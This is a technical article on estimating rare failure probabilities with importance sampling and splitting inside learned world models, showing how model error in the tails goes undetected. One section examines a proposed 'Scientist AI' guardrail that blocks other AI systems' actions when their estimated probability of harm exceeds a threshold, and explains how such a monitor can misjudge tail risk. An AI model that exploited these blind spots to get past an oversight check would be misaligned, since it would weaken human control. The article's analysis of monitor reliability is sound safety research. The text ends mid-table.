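# Rare-event sampling in learned world models: why tail probabilities collect model error

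## What is a rare-event sampler, and what changes when the simulator is learned?

A rare-event sampler estimates very small probabilities by computer simulation. Engineers use it for outcomes like the collapse of a structure or the collision of two aircraft, which are so improbable that an ordinary batch of simulation runs contains none of them. The sampler makes the outcome common in simulation, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, traces the two main families, importance sampling and splitting, to the 1950s.

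In the classical setting, the simulator is a set of hand-written equations, such as the laws of motion of an aircraft. It can also be a learned world model, which is fitted to data to predict how a system evolves. Rare-event samplers work just as readily on a learned model, but they then estimate the failure probability of the model rather than of the system. How close the two probabilities are depends on how the model behaves in the states that were rarest in its training data.

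### The cost of plain simulation

Let x stand for everything random in one simulation run, for instance the gusts along a flight path. The simulator gives each x a probability density f(x), and each x either ends in failure or does not. Write I(x) = 1 for a failure and I(x) = 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx.

Plain (Monte Carlo) simulation draws N values of x from f and reports the fraction that fail, which is an unbiased estimate of p. *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret, 2011) gives the variance of this estimate as p(1 − p)/N. The relative error is the standard deviation divided by p, or √((1 − p)/(Np)), and for a fixed N it grows without limit as p shrinks. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p runs.

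For example, let X be a standard normal variable, and let failure mean that X exceeds 5. The failure probability is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and plain simulation needs about 350 million draws to estimate it to within 10%. At one second per draw, that takes eleven years of computing. A sample of a million draws contains no failures about three times in four.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws x from a different density q, the proposal, which favours failures. It then gives each draw a weight that undoes the favour. The weight comes from multiplying and dividing the integrand by q(x):

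p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The last expression is the expected value of I(x)·w(x) when x is drawn from q, with w(x) = f(x)/q(x). The average of I(x)·w(x) over N draws from q therefore has expected value exactly p for any N, as long as q can produce every failure that f can produce.

In the example, take as the proposal a normal distribution centred at 5 with standard deviation 1. The weight works out as w(x) = exp(12.5 − 5x). About half of the draws now fail, and each failure counts for very little: 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 5, and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 6. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, give the variance of the estimate as

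(1/N) · (∫ I(x) f(x)²/q(x) dx − p²).

For this proposal the integral is about 6.68 p², so the squared relative error is 5.68/N, and 570 draws give a relative error of 10%. Plain simulation needs about 600,000 times as many draws for the same error.

The same formula shows that the best proposal is f restricted to the failures and rescaled by 1/p. Every draw from it fails and has weight p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because writing it down requires knowing p. Practical methods try to approximate it, but a bad approximation can be worse than sampling from f directly. Art Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. In the running example, with the proposal still centred at 5, the estimate has infinite variance if the proposal's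 standard deviation is below about 0.71, because very rare draws far out in the tail carry enormous weights.

A proposal can also miss part of the failure region. Suppose failure means X above 5 or below −5. The proposal centred at 5 will in practice never produce a value below −5, so the estimate will be half the true probability, and the spread of the draws will not show the error.

For a simulator that evolves in steps, x is the whole run. Its density is the density of the starting state times the density of each step given the one before, and the weight is a product of ratios, one for each step. The derivation doesn't depend on anything outside the simulator, so it still holds when f is a learned model's density and I marks the model's own failures. The estimate is unbiased for the failure probability of whichever simulator is used.

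The proposal in the example was easy to choose because we knew where the failures were. Adaptive methods find them in rounds. The cross-entropy method starts from a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another). The fit needs failures to learn from, but failures are rare, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes. The method therefore works through a sequence of intermediate failure regions, each rarer than the last, as *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes. In the running example, the standard deviation stays at 1 and each round keeps the highest tenth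 of the draws. The first round draws from the standard normal, keeps the values above 1.28 and refits the mean to about 1.75. Later rounds do the same with weighted draws, and the mean moves to 3.3 and then to 4.8. Once enough draws exceed 5, the method no longer needs an easier target, and the mean settles near 5.2. Researchers have used the method to estimate failure probabilities for aircraft collision avoidance systems.

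### Splitting

Splitting does not change the simulator's random draws. It uses a score function, which measures progress toward failure (for example, how close two aircraft are), and a series of levels of that score. A run must pass every level before it fails, so the failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities: the chance of reaching the first level, times the chance of reaching the second for runs that reached the first, and so on up to failure.

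Suppose the probability of failure, p, is 10⁻⁶. We set six levels, the last of which is failure itself, so that one run in ten reaches the first level and one in ten of the runs that reach each level go on to the next. The procedure then works as follows.

1. Start n runs. Stop each one when it reaches the first level, and save its state there. About a tenth of the runs get that far.
2. Drop the others. Copy the saved states at random until there are n runs again, and continue each copy with fresh random numbers, so that the copies drift apart.
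3. Record the fraction that reaches the second level, save those states, and repeat up to the sixth level.
4. Multiply the six recorded fractions. Each is near 0.1, and the product is near 10⁻⁶.

If the stages were independent, the squared relative error with n runs per stage would be about 6 × [(1 − 0.1)/0.1]/n = 54/n. A 10% error would then take about 5,400 runs per stage, or about 32,000 in all, against 100 million for plain simulation. The actual number of runs needed is higher because copies of one ancestor resemble each other. The variance also depends on where the levels are placed, and Bréhier notes that it is smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal. With five levels at 0.2 and a last one at about 0.003, the product is still 10⁻⁶ but the variance is six times as large.

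Since nobody knows the right levels beforehand, adaptive multilevel splitting sets them as it goes. Each iteration removes the k lowest-scoring of n runs, replaces them with new runs that score higher than all those removed, and multiplies the estimate by (1 − k/n). *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate is unbiased for every k if the replacements come from exactly the right conditional distribution, a condition that real applications rarely meet. For large n, the squared relative error is approximately −ln(p)/n, so a 10% error at p = 10⁻⁶ requires about 1,400 runs and, when k is 1, about 19,000 replacements.

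Importance sampling requires changing the random draws and evaluating the densities f and q, while splitting only requires saving a state, copying it and restarting from it. A learned world model often makes both methods easy, because it can start from any state, may output its step probabilities explicitly, and runs in large parallel batches.

### The learned simulator

A learned world model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a state of the system, and perhaps an action, and predicts the next state or a probability distribution over it. Its training data are records of a state, any action taken, and the state that followed. Training adjusts the function until the recorded next states become probable. To simulate the system, one feeds each predicted state back in as the next input.

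The usual test of a learned simulator averages its prediction error over data held out from training. The held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so rare events are just as rare in them. For a system that fails once in a million runs, a test set of ten thousand runs has about a 1% chance of containing even one failure.

People run samplers in such models partly for speed. Dubourg and colleagues estimate that simulation methods can need between a thousand and a million runs, which is infeasible when each run is a long finite-element calculation (the standard numerical method for stresses in a structure). Engineers therefore fit a surrogate, a fast approximation of the slow simulator, to a limited number of its runs. In *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, a review from the French electricity company EDF, Bousquet (2024) notes that even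 splitting can require too many simulator calls, and calls the switch to surrogates a gamble. In this setting, engineers can still check results against the trusted simulator, though doing so is slow.

In other cases, there is no original simulator to check against. For example, no one has equations for how other drivers behave at a junction. A Stanford AI Lab article on black-box safety validation explains that the disturbance model, which gives the probability of everything the environment might do to the system under test, can come from expert knowledge or from real-world data. If it comes from data, f itself is fitted to that data. It can then be checked only against the real world, where failures are rare and waiting for them may be dangerous.

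### Sampling error and model error

Write p for the failure probability of the system, m for the failure probability of the learned model, and e for the sampler's estimate. Then

e − p = (e − m) + (m − p).

The first bracket is sampling error, which comes from using a finite number of runs and shrinks as runs are added. The second is model error, which more runs do not change.

Suppose a model fitted to the standard normal variable has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1. An error of that size is typical with a sample of 200 observations. In the model, the probability of exceeding 5 is 9.6 × 10⁻⁷, more than three times the true value. About 500 importance-sampling draws bring the estimate to within 10% of 9.6 × 10⁻⁷, and 50,000 draws bring it to within 1% of the same wrong number. The error bar computed from the draws measures only the first bracket. In a richer model,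 the second bracket can also include false failures, which occur only in the model, and missed failures, which occur only in the system.

Dubourg and colleagues consider it often impossible to quantify the model error that a surrogate introduces. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few runs of the original simulator and shrinks as runs are added, from the randomness in x, which is part of the problem and does not shrink. Bousquet finds that most surrogate methods lack the guarantees that a certification authority would want. Many of these methods converge to the true probability as the training set grows, but this helps little when each training point takes so much computation that the set will stay small.

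Few experiments run a sampler inside a learned model and compare the result with a reference. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) did so for three simulated machines in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*. They trained a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that maps a normal distribution onto the distribution of the data, on the outcomes of between 100,000 and a million simulated runs. They then applied the cross-entropy method in the flow's input space and compared the estimated failure probability with the failure rate in one to ten million further runs of the original simulator.

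| Machine | Failure probability in the original simulator | Mean relative error of the estimate | Standard deviation of that error across repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.0072 | +46% | 5.6 points |
| Cornering racecar | 0.0062 | −4% | 1.2 points |
| F-16 with automatic ground avoidance | 0.0043 | −61% | 0.1 points |

In the F-16 row, twenty repeats agreed to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but their estimates were 61% too low. Someone who had only the repeats would have reported a very precise estimate without seeing this error.

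However, the flow should not be blamed for all of the 61%. The sampler added a second approximation to the learned distribution by counting every point inside an ellipsoid, fitted around a set of representative failure points, as a failure. An ellipsoid around the corners of a box also includes points outside the box, which may explain why the robot's estimate was too high. The sampler can also be at fault even when repeated runs agree closely. When Kruse and colleagues ran the same cross-entropy method in the original coordinates, it underestimated the F-16's failure probability by almost 100%, again with no visible spread between runs.

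These conditions were also mild, because the failure probabilities were between 0.4% and 0.7%, high enough to estimate easily with plain simulation. At that rate, the F-16's million training runs would have included about 4,000 failures. With a failure probability of one in a million, the same number of runs would include about one.

### Probability of harm as a safety check

The distinction matters in practice for a proposal in AI safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates causal theories of the observed data and weighs them by their probability. Its inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. One intended use is as a guardrail on other AI systems. When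 another system proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action leads to harm and block it if the estimate is above a set threshold.

Any sensible threshold for a catastrophic harm is very small, so the guardrail would depend on a tail probability from a learned world model. The inference machine could in principle train entirely on simulations from that model. Bengio and colleagues count this as an advantage, because simulation can supply high-risk scenarios that real data seldom contain. But real data also did the least to correct the world model in those scenarios. If the only check on a harm probability is more simulation from the same model, it reduces the sampling error but leaves the model error unchanged.

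The proposal addresses part of this. According to it, a model fitted in the usual way can be overconfident, so that a search through it turns up "false treasures" that do not exist in reality. The proposed method averages over many theories, weighting each by its posterior probability (its probability given the prior and the data), so that a harm predicted by only some plausible theories still raises the estimate. In 2024, Bengio and others had also proposed acting on a cautious upper bound on harm instead of an average. Averaging cannot help with a harm that no theory in the collection predicts.

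*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the same design. It defines safety relative to the posterior and leaves open whether the data are enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. More computing power brings the predictor closer to the posterior, much as more runs bring a sampler's estimate closer to m, but bringing the posterior closer to the world takes better data.

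## Why does a search for failures collect the model's errors?

A model can learn about failures only from the few failures in its training data. If the training set consists of N independent draws from the system, a region of probability p contains Np of them on average. For a region that the system enters once in a billion draws, a million-point training set contains 0.001 points on average, and the chance that it contains none is 99.9%. The model still makes predictions there, but they depend on how the fitted function extends beyond the data. A rare-event sampler takes most of its draws from such regions.

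*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the safety problems of automated driving to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the high dimensionality of traffic (a scene takes many variables to describe). A few recorded near-collisions cannot cover the many ways one can happen. Accuracy can fall toward the tail even where some data exist. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) describes an emulator, a learned stand-in for a climate model, whose errors in the extreme quantiles stay mostly within 10% but grow toward the highest quantiles because rarer events provide less training signal.

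### How false failures enter the estimate

Let a be the probability that a state fails in both the system and the model, b the probability of a false failure, and c the probability of a missed failure. The system fails with probability p = a + c and the model with probability m = a + b, so the model error m − p equals b − c. A sampler that draws the model's failures in proportion to their probability, as the ideal proposal does, draws a false one with probability b/(a + b).

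In the earlier example, X is a standard normal variable and failure means X above 5, which has probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose that a model fitted to 100,000 draws gets this boundary right but also classifies X between −5 and −4.5 as failure. This false failure region has probability 3.11 × 10⁻⁶. The training set contains 0.31 points from the region on average, and nearly three times in four it contains none, so the data may include no evidence of the error. A random test set of 100,000 points is just as likely to miss the region.

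The model's failure probability is now 3.40 × 10⁻⁶, about 12 times too high. False failures make up about three in a million draws in plain simulation of the model, but 92% of the draws from an ideal sampler. The sampler raises the frequency of real failures by the same factor, 1/m or about 294,000, because nothing in the model distinguishes them from false ones.

As before, more draws only narrow the interval around the wrong probability. If the proposal draws half its values from a normal distribution centred at 5 and half from one centred at −5, each with standard deviation 1, then 120,000 draws give a 95% confidence interval from 3.33 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.47 × 10⁻⁶, far above the true value.

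The effect of a false pocket on the estimate depends on where the pocket is. One between −7 and −6.9 would add only 1.3 × 10⁻¹², which is negligible next to the real failures. A planner that searches a learned model for the single best state can be misled by a false pocket however improbable it is, because the planner does not weight states by their probability.

*Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) gives a general form of this argument. Its surrogate predicts a safety margin, which is zero or negative when the system fails. The surrogate can misclassify a state only if its error there is at least as large as the true margin, so accuracy matters most near the failure boundary. For a fixed proposal, the paper bounds the expected error of the estimate by a sampling-error term plus a model-error term that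 depends on the surrogate's average error under the proposal.

Their first experiment has four separate failure regions and a true failure probability of 1.21 × 10⁻⁶, obtained from a billion plain simulations. They trained two surrogates, each with about 200 evaluations of the true function. The surrogate trained on points close to the estimated failure boundary and spread across the four regions gave an estimate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁶. The other, trained on points chosen at random from the same proposals, gave 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, more than a third too low. Since the sampler and the type of surrogate were the same, the difference came from where the training points lay. These surrogates map a fixed input to a margin, which is simpler than predicting how a system evolves over many steps.

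### How errors multiply across levels

Splitting estimates the failure probability as a product of conditional probabilities, so relative errors in these factors multiply. The earlier example has six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.10. If the learned model makes each of them 0.12, the estimate is 1.2⁶ ≈ 3 times the true value. If it makes each of them 0.08, the estimate is about a quarter of the true value. Rarer failures need more levels, and with nine levels, the same 20% overestimate per level makes the result about five times the true value.

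The errors are also unlikely to be equal across stages. Suppose the training data are a million recorded runs of the system. About 100,000 of them reach the first level, 10,000 the second, and only ten the fifth. Estimating each conditional probability by counting these runs would give a relative error of 0.3% at the first stage, 30% at the fifth and 95% at the sixth. A learned model can do better than counting if what it learns from ordinary runs also holds near failure, and worse if it doesn't. The splitting procedure uses the same number of simulated runs at every stage, so all six fractions look equally reliable.

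Adaptive importance sampling has a related weakness. In the version that Gao and Karniadakis analyse, the sampler replaces the sharp line between safe and failing states with a gradual transition and narrows it at each stage. They bound how far a surrogate's error can shift the next proposal. This bound is inversely proportional to the width of the transition, so the same error can shift the proposal further at a late stage. The bound covers one stage at a time, and they leave the accumulated shift over a whole run to future work.

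Errors can also build up within a single run, because a learned world model takes its own predictions as inputs. Ke, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning emulators of dynamic global vegetation models*, measured this with emulators of 19 models of the carbon exchange between land and air. When the emulators ran on their own output, they explained a median of 30% of the variance in monthly local anomalies in the first year after training and 22% in the second. With the correct history supplied at each step, they explained 53% and 51%.

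### Why missed failures stay hidden

An engineer who can check individual states against a trusted simulator will find the false pocket quickly. Each sampled failure has a 92% chance of being false, so two checks reveal the problem 99% of the time.

The model can also make the opposite error. If the system also fails when X is below −5 but the model marks that region as safe, the true failure probability is 5.73 × 10⁻⁷ and the model's estimate is half that, 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Every failure the sampler draws is real, so the engineer can't find the error by checking them. The missed failures are among the states the model marks as safe, and an engineer checking those at random would need about 3.5 million checks to find one.

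Checking states that come close to failing can reveal a boundary that the model has put slightly in the wrong place, but it is less useful for finding a separate failure region surrounded by states with comfortable margins. Renganathan and Booth note that an earlier method, which chooses its samples with a surrogate, can miss isolated failure regions if its first training points are not diverse enough. Their own method always takes some samples from the original distribution f, so that the samples eventually cover the whole space. But this guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples, and it would take about a million samples from f alone to hit a region of probability one in a million.

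False and missed failures can also cancel, since the model error is b − c. The model then gives the right failure probability even though it gets the failures themselves wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found a milder case of this when it compared runs of robot control policies in learned world models with reference runs of the same policies. Some of the models whose success rates agreed well with the reference still misrepresented which failures occurred or when. Such agreement may not carry over to another policy or a rarer failure, because nothing keeps b and c equal.

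### What pushes the estimate up or down

In *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations*, Šehić and Karamehmedović (2020) observe that standard surrogates tend to either over-predict or under-predict rare events, and that too small a training set can bias the result. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the kind of model error and on how the user has defined failure.

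Smoothing usually lowers the estimate. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average outcome for each input, and these averages vary less than the outcomes. If the predictions for our standard normal variable have a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, the probability of exceeding 5 falls to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, about a twentieth of the true value. The narrowing was stronger in the vegetation emulators. The standard deviation of their local monthly anomalies was a median of 0.66 times the true one, and they understated the 1st and 99th percentiles by medians of 37% and 34%. Ke and colleagues think some of this may be because the emulators received different weather records from those used to run the original models. Values this extreme are also far more common than the failures rare-event samplers look for.

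*Learning Response-Statistic Shifts and Parametric Roll Episodes from Wave–Vessel Time Series* (2026) reports a similar effect in models of ships rolling in waves. Training on squared error usually gave the best average accuracy but could underrepresent rare, large rolls. In a toy problem in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (2025), a model trained the same way fitted the region with plenty of data but failed to infer the extreme region, where it had no data. A generative model can avoid much of the narrowing because it draws from a predicted distribution instead of returning an average. The climate emulator described earlier is generative, and it understated the most extreme quantiles only modestly, for relative humidity and wind speed. However, it predicted monthly averages, whose extremes are milder and easier to match than those of daily weather.

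A model that leaves out a cause of failure also lowers the estimated failure probability, and training mostly on successes can have this effect. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a recorded attempt in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton, while the world model generates a video of a clean lift. The paper attributes this error to training on mostly successful attempts. The baseline world models in *DreamTrue* (2026) also overstated success rates, most clearly for policies that often failed, because they generated successful endings for failed grasps. A sampler searching for dropped objects in such a model would find too few.

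The same model can err in both directions, though. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful robot demonstrations and re-ran them to find which now failed. In one group of simulated tasks, a released world model gave success-like scores to 79% of 484 confirmed failures. In another group, it gave such scores to only 2.5% of failures, but it also scored 99.7% of successful runs as failures.

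Instability in the model tends to raise the estimated failure probability when failure means crossing a limit. If each step of a simulated run enlarges an existing error by 20%, an error of 1% of the state's size becomes as large as the state itself after about 25 steps. The run can then cross the limit even if the real system never would. Suppose this happens once in 100,000 runs of an otherwise correct model, and the real system fails once in a million runs. Then about ten in eleven of the model's failures are artefacts. Splitting copies these runs many times because their scores rise quickly.

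The estimate can also be too high because a curve fitted to ordinary data has too heavy a tail. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) gives an example from soil slopes whose strength varies randomly from place to place. Importance sampling with the computationally intensive model put the failure probability at 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ (interval 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 12.0 × 10⁻⁴). A lognormal distribution fitted to a thousand ordinary random samples gave 2.4 × 10⁻³, or 2.7 times as much, and a surrogate fitted to the same samples gave 1.6 × 10⁻³. If the importance-sampling estimate is right, those samples would contain only about one failure. In an earlier study of a similar slope, the surrogate was inaccurate near the failure boundary until training points from the failure region were added.

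### What the sampler itself contributes

A sampler that works correctly does not create model error. Plain simulation of the pocket model converges to the same 3.40 × 10⁻⁶, and 92% of its failures are also false. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) has the same issue without using a rare-event sampler. It estimates weather extremes from 10,560 years simulated by a learned climate emulator, and states that the estimates are reliable under the critical assumption that the emulator mimics real weather well.

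Importance sampling makes the wrong value look precise. A batch of 100,000 plain runs of the pocket model has about a 70% chance of containing no failures. In that case, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 3 in 100,000, which is also true of the system. Importance sampling with the same number of draws gives 3.40 × 10⁻⁶ with a margin of about 2%.

Adaptive samplers can add their own error because they use earlier samples to determine where to sample next. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, compare them to a greedy search, which moves toward whatever currently looks closest to failure and can get stuck in a local optimum. In one of their examples, most of the early high-scoring samples lead away from the most probable failures. Some runs found the main failure region and others missed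 it, so the estimates from 100 runs formed two clusters. In a second example, local optima surround the starting region so completely that a run has very little chance of reaching the main failures.

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* reports another test, with three failure regions, in which an existing sampler missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) found that the bias of two existing methods tended to grow as failures became rarer and samples fewer. All of these tests used exact functions, so the errors came from the samplers alone.

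In a learned model, a false failure region can attract the search in the same way. Suppose we run the cross-entropy method on the pocket model. Each round takes 1,000 draws from a single normal proposal with standard deviation 1 and keeps the 10% nearest to a failure in the model. The pocket starts 4.5 from the centre and the real failures start at 5, so about 74% of the draws kept in the first round are on the pocket's side, and the proposal's mean moves to about −0.8. In about two runs out of three, the second round keeps no draws from the other side. In those runs, the mean jumps to about −2.4 and later rounds move it into the pocket. The final estimate is about 3.11 × 10⁻⁶, all of it from false failures.

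As with the earlier proposal that missed half of the failures, the spread of the draws would not reveal the omission. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes this as a general danger of poorly chosen proposals. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves a related result about stopping once the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance. With high probability, this rule stops the sampling by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, not on the problem. A small estimated variance is therefore necessary for an accurate result but not sufficient.

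The two kinds of error can cancel. The simple proposal centred at 5 almost never draws a value below −4.5, so on the pocket model it would miss the pocket and give about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which is the correct probability for the system but not for the model. A more thorough sampler would find the pocket and give an estimate 12 times too high for the system.

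## How can an accurate model give a wrong tail probability?

Developers usually judge a learned model by its prediction error, by how closely its distribution matches the data, or by whether it reproduces a set of test runs. A model can score well on any of these while its failure probability m is far from the system's failure probability p.

### Errors in the safety margin

Sampling a surrogate can give the wrong failure probability however accurate the surrogate is, as Li and Xiu showed in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (2010). Their surrogates predict a safety margin g(x), and the system fails when the margin is strictly below zero. In their simplest counterexample, the true margin is exactly zero for every input x, so the system never fails and p = 0. The surrogate predicts a margin of −1/N, so its error is 1/N at every input and tends to zero as N grows. But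 the predicted margin is always negative, so the surrogate's failure probability m is 1 for every N. If the surrogate is sin(kx)/N instead, m is about 1/2.

Accuracy here means uniform convergence, which requires the largest error at any input to tend to zero. Few tests of a learned model are this strict, so the second counterexample uses the more common mean-square error. The input is uniform between −1 and 1, and the true margin is −1 for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so the true failure probability is p = 1/2. Polynomials of increasing degree fit this jump with a mean-square error that tends to zero, but they oscillate around the true value and dip below zero over about half of the positive side. The surrogate's failure probability therefore stays near 3/4. Li and Stinis (2015), in *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement*, call direct sampling of a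 surrogate "fundamentally flawed". Both papers correct the estimate by running the original simulator on samples near the failure boundary.

These counterexamples are extreme because half or more of the inputs lie exactly on the failure boundary, where the smallest error can change the classification. If a surrogate's error never exceeds δ, the difference between m and p is at most the probability of inputs whose true margin is within δ of zero. This probability shrinks to zero as δ does, unless a nonzero fraction of inputs have a margin of exactly zero. So for most systems a sufficiently accurate surrogate gives the right probability, but rare failures require much more accuracy than common ones.

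In the running example, where failure means X above 5, the margin is 5 − X. A surrogate whose margin is 0.1 too low everywhere puts the boundary at 4.9, which makes m 67% too high. If failure meant X above 2, the same error would make m only 26% too high. With the boundary at 5, the margin error must be below about 0.018 to keep m within 10% of p.

*Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (Wagner, Latz and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error in the failure probability for systems whose equations a computer solves approximately. The bound behaves like the solver's error multiplied by an approximation of the failure probability, so it shrinks as failures become rarer. The proof requires a convex failure region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, which excludes a region with two separate parts, such as X above 5 or below −5. The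 result also relies on a known accuracy for the solver, which an engineer can improve by refining the grid. A learned model has no such guarantee of accuracy in states where it had no data.

### Distances between distributions

In the examples above, the surrogate replaced only the margin, and the distribution of the inputs was exact. A learned world model also approximates the distribution, so its accuracy is measured as a distance between two probability distributions over whole runs.

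Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between the model and the real system is 0.001, every probability computed from the model is within 0.001 of the true one. That error is small for an event with probability 0.3, but if the model's probability is 10⁻⁶, the true probability can be anything from zero to about 10⁻³. It would be about 10⁻³ if, for instance, the system behaved exactly like the model 99.9% of the time and failed the other 0.1%.

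Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is closer to what training minimises. It is the average, over real runs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the model's density, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Maximising the likelihood of a large data set amounts to minimising this quantity.

Suppose it is 0.01 nats for a whole run. Contributions from successive steps add up, so a run of 100 steps could have 0.0001 nats at each. Sorting runs into failures and non-failures cannot increase relative entropy, which gives

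p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − m)] ≤ 0.01.

With m = 10⁻⁶, the largest p that satisfies this is about 1.6 × 10⁻³. (At p = 0.00157, the first term is 0.01155 and the second is −0.00157.) The true failure probability can therefore be about 1,600 times the model's. The constraint is weak because relative entropy weights each log ratio by the true probability of the run. The natural logarithm of 1,600 is only 7.4, and that log ratio applies to just 0.16% of runs.

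That is a worst case, and ordinary errors are usually smaller, but both can have the same relative entropy. The narrowed model from the previous section, with a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, has a relative entropy of 0.012 nats, and its m is about a twentieth of the true value. For the same m and relative entropy, the inequality allows a true probability as high as 1.2 × 10⁻³, more than 80,000 times m.

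### Bounds that follow the tail

Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis found relative entropy unhelpful for rare events, where relative error usually matters more than absolute error (*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, 2013). They instead derived bounds from a family of distances called Rényi divergences. Let u be the true density of a run divided by the model's density. Relative entropy depends only on the average of ln u, but bounding a rare event requires control over all the moments of ln u (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, 2019). The Rényi divergence of order α provides this kind of control because it depends on the average of u^α, which gives large ratios heavy weight.

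The upper bound in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) can be written as

p ≤ m^(1 − 1/α) · (E[u^α])^(1/α) for every α > 1,

where E is an average over the model's runs. One chooses the α that makes the right-hand side smallest. For large α, the first factor is close to m itself, so the bound can shrink almost in proportion to m. In the limit it becomes p ≤ m times the largest value of u.

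For the narrowed model, the best α is about 5.1, which gives a bound of 6.1 × 10⁻⁷. This is about twice the true value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, while the relative-entropy bound was 4,000 times the true value. The result is even better for a model that is too wide. With a standard deviation of 1.05, u never exceeds 1.05, so p is at most 1.05m.

The bound requires E[u^α], which is hard to estimate. For the narrowed model, more than a third of this average comes from |X| > 5, and a training set of 100,000 draws would probably contain no such values. The bound therefore limits p only under an assumption about the tail, and that assumption has to come from outside the training data. Birrell and colleagues illustrate the problem with 124 recorded battery lifetimes, very few of which lie in the tails. They have the user specify how far the true tail might depart from the fitted one, an approach that leads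 toward the conservative estimators covered later.

The bound also becomes uninformative over long runs. Dupuis and colleagues show that it gives only p ≤ 1 once the relative entropy exceeds −ln m, which is 13.8 nats for m = 10⁻⁶. A model with an error of 0.02 nats per step passes that threshold in about 700 steps.

### Sensitivity of the exponent

Small probabilities often depend exponentially on a property of the system. If we write p = e^(−E), a probability of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to E = 13.8. If a model gets E wrong by 10%, its estimate of this probability is off by a factor of about 4. For p = 10⁻¹², E is 27.6, and the same 10% error puts the estimate off by a factor of about 16.

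This explains why a 5% error in the standard deviation σ more than tripled the failure probability in the first section. The main part of the exponent for a normal variable is x²/(2σ²). At x = 5, raising σ from 1 to 1.05 lowers this term from 12.5 to 11.3, which alone multiplies the probability by 3.2.

Dupuis and colleagues also bound this sensitivity, defined as the rate at which ln p changes with a model parameter. In the running example with σ as the parameter, the exact sensitivity is 26, so raising σ by 0.1% raises p by about 2.6%. A classical Cramér–Rao-type bound, which grows like 1/√p, gives about 2,600, while their bound gives 34. Their bound holds for every event whose probability is at least a chosen threshold, so it needs no separate rare-event simulation for each kind of failure. However, it applies only to small changes in parameters the model already has, so it cannot reveal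 a missing cause of failure.

### What an acceptance test can miss

A developer can also compare the model with the system run by run and accept it if they agree. Suppose the model is wrong only when some event occurs, and the event has probability r in each test run. The chance that N independent runs all miss it is

(1 − r)^N.

For r = 0.0024 and N = 100, the probability of never seeing the event is 0.79. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 1,250 runs, or about three million if the event has a probability of one in a million. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

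In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) tested this law and its consequences on code world models, which are simulators that a language model writes as computer programs. A program passes the acceptance test if every step it predicts matches the true system within a small tolerance on 40 runs of random actions.

In the simplest system, a cart moves along a line for 80 steps and stops if it reaches a wall. A small reward lies far to the left and a larger one far to the right, behind the wall, so the best plan is to go left. Aguilar Martín removed the wall from an otherwise exact model and gave the model to a planner. At each step, the planner simulates about 200 action sequences, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again.

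| Wall position | Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Return when planning with the true model | Return when planning without the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
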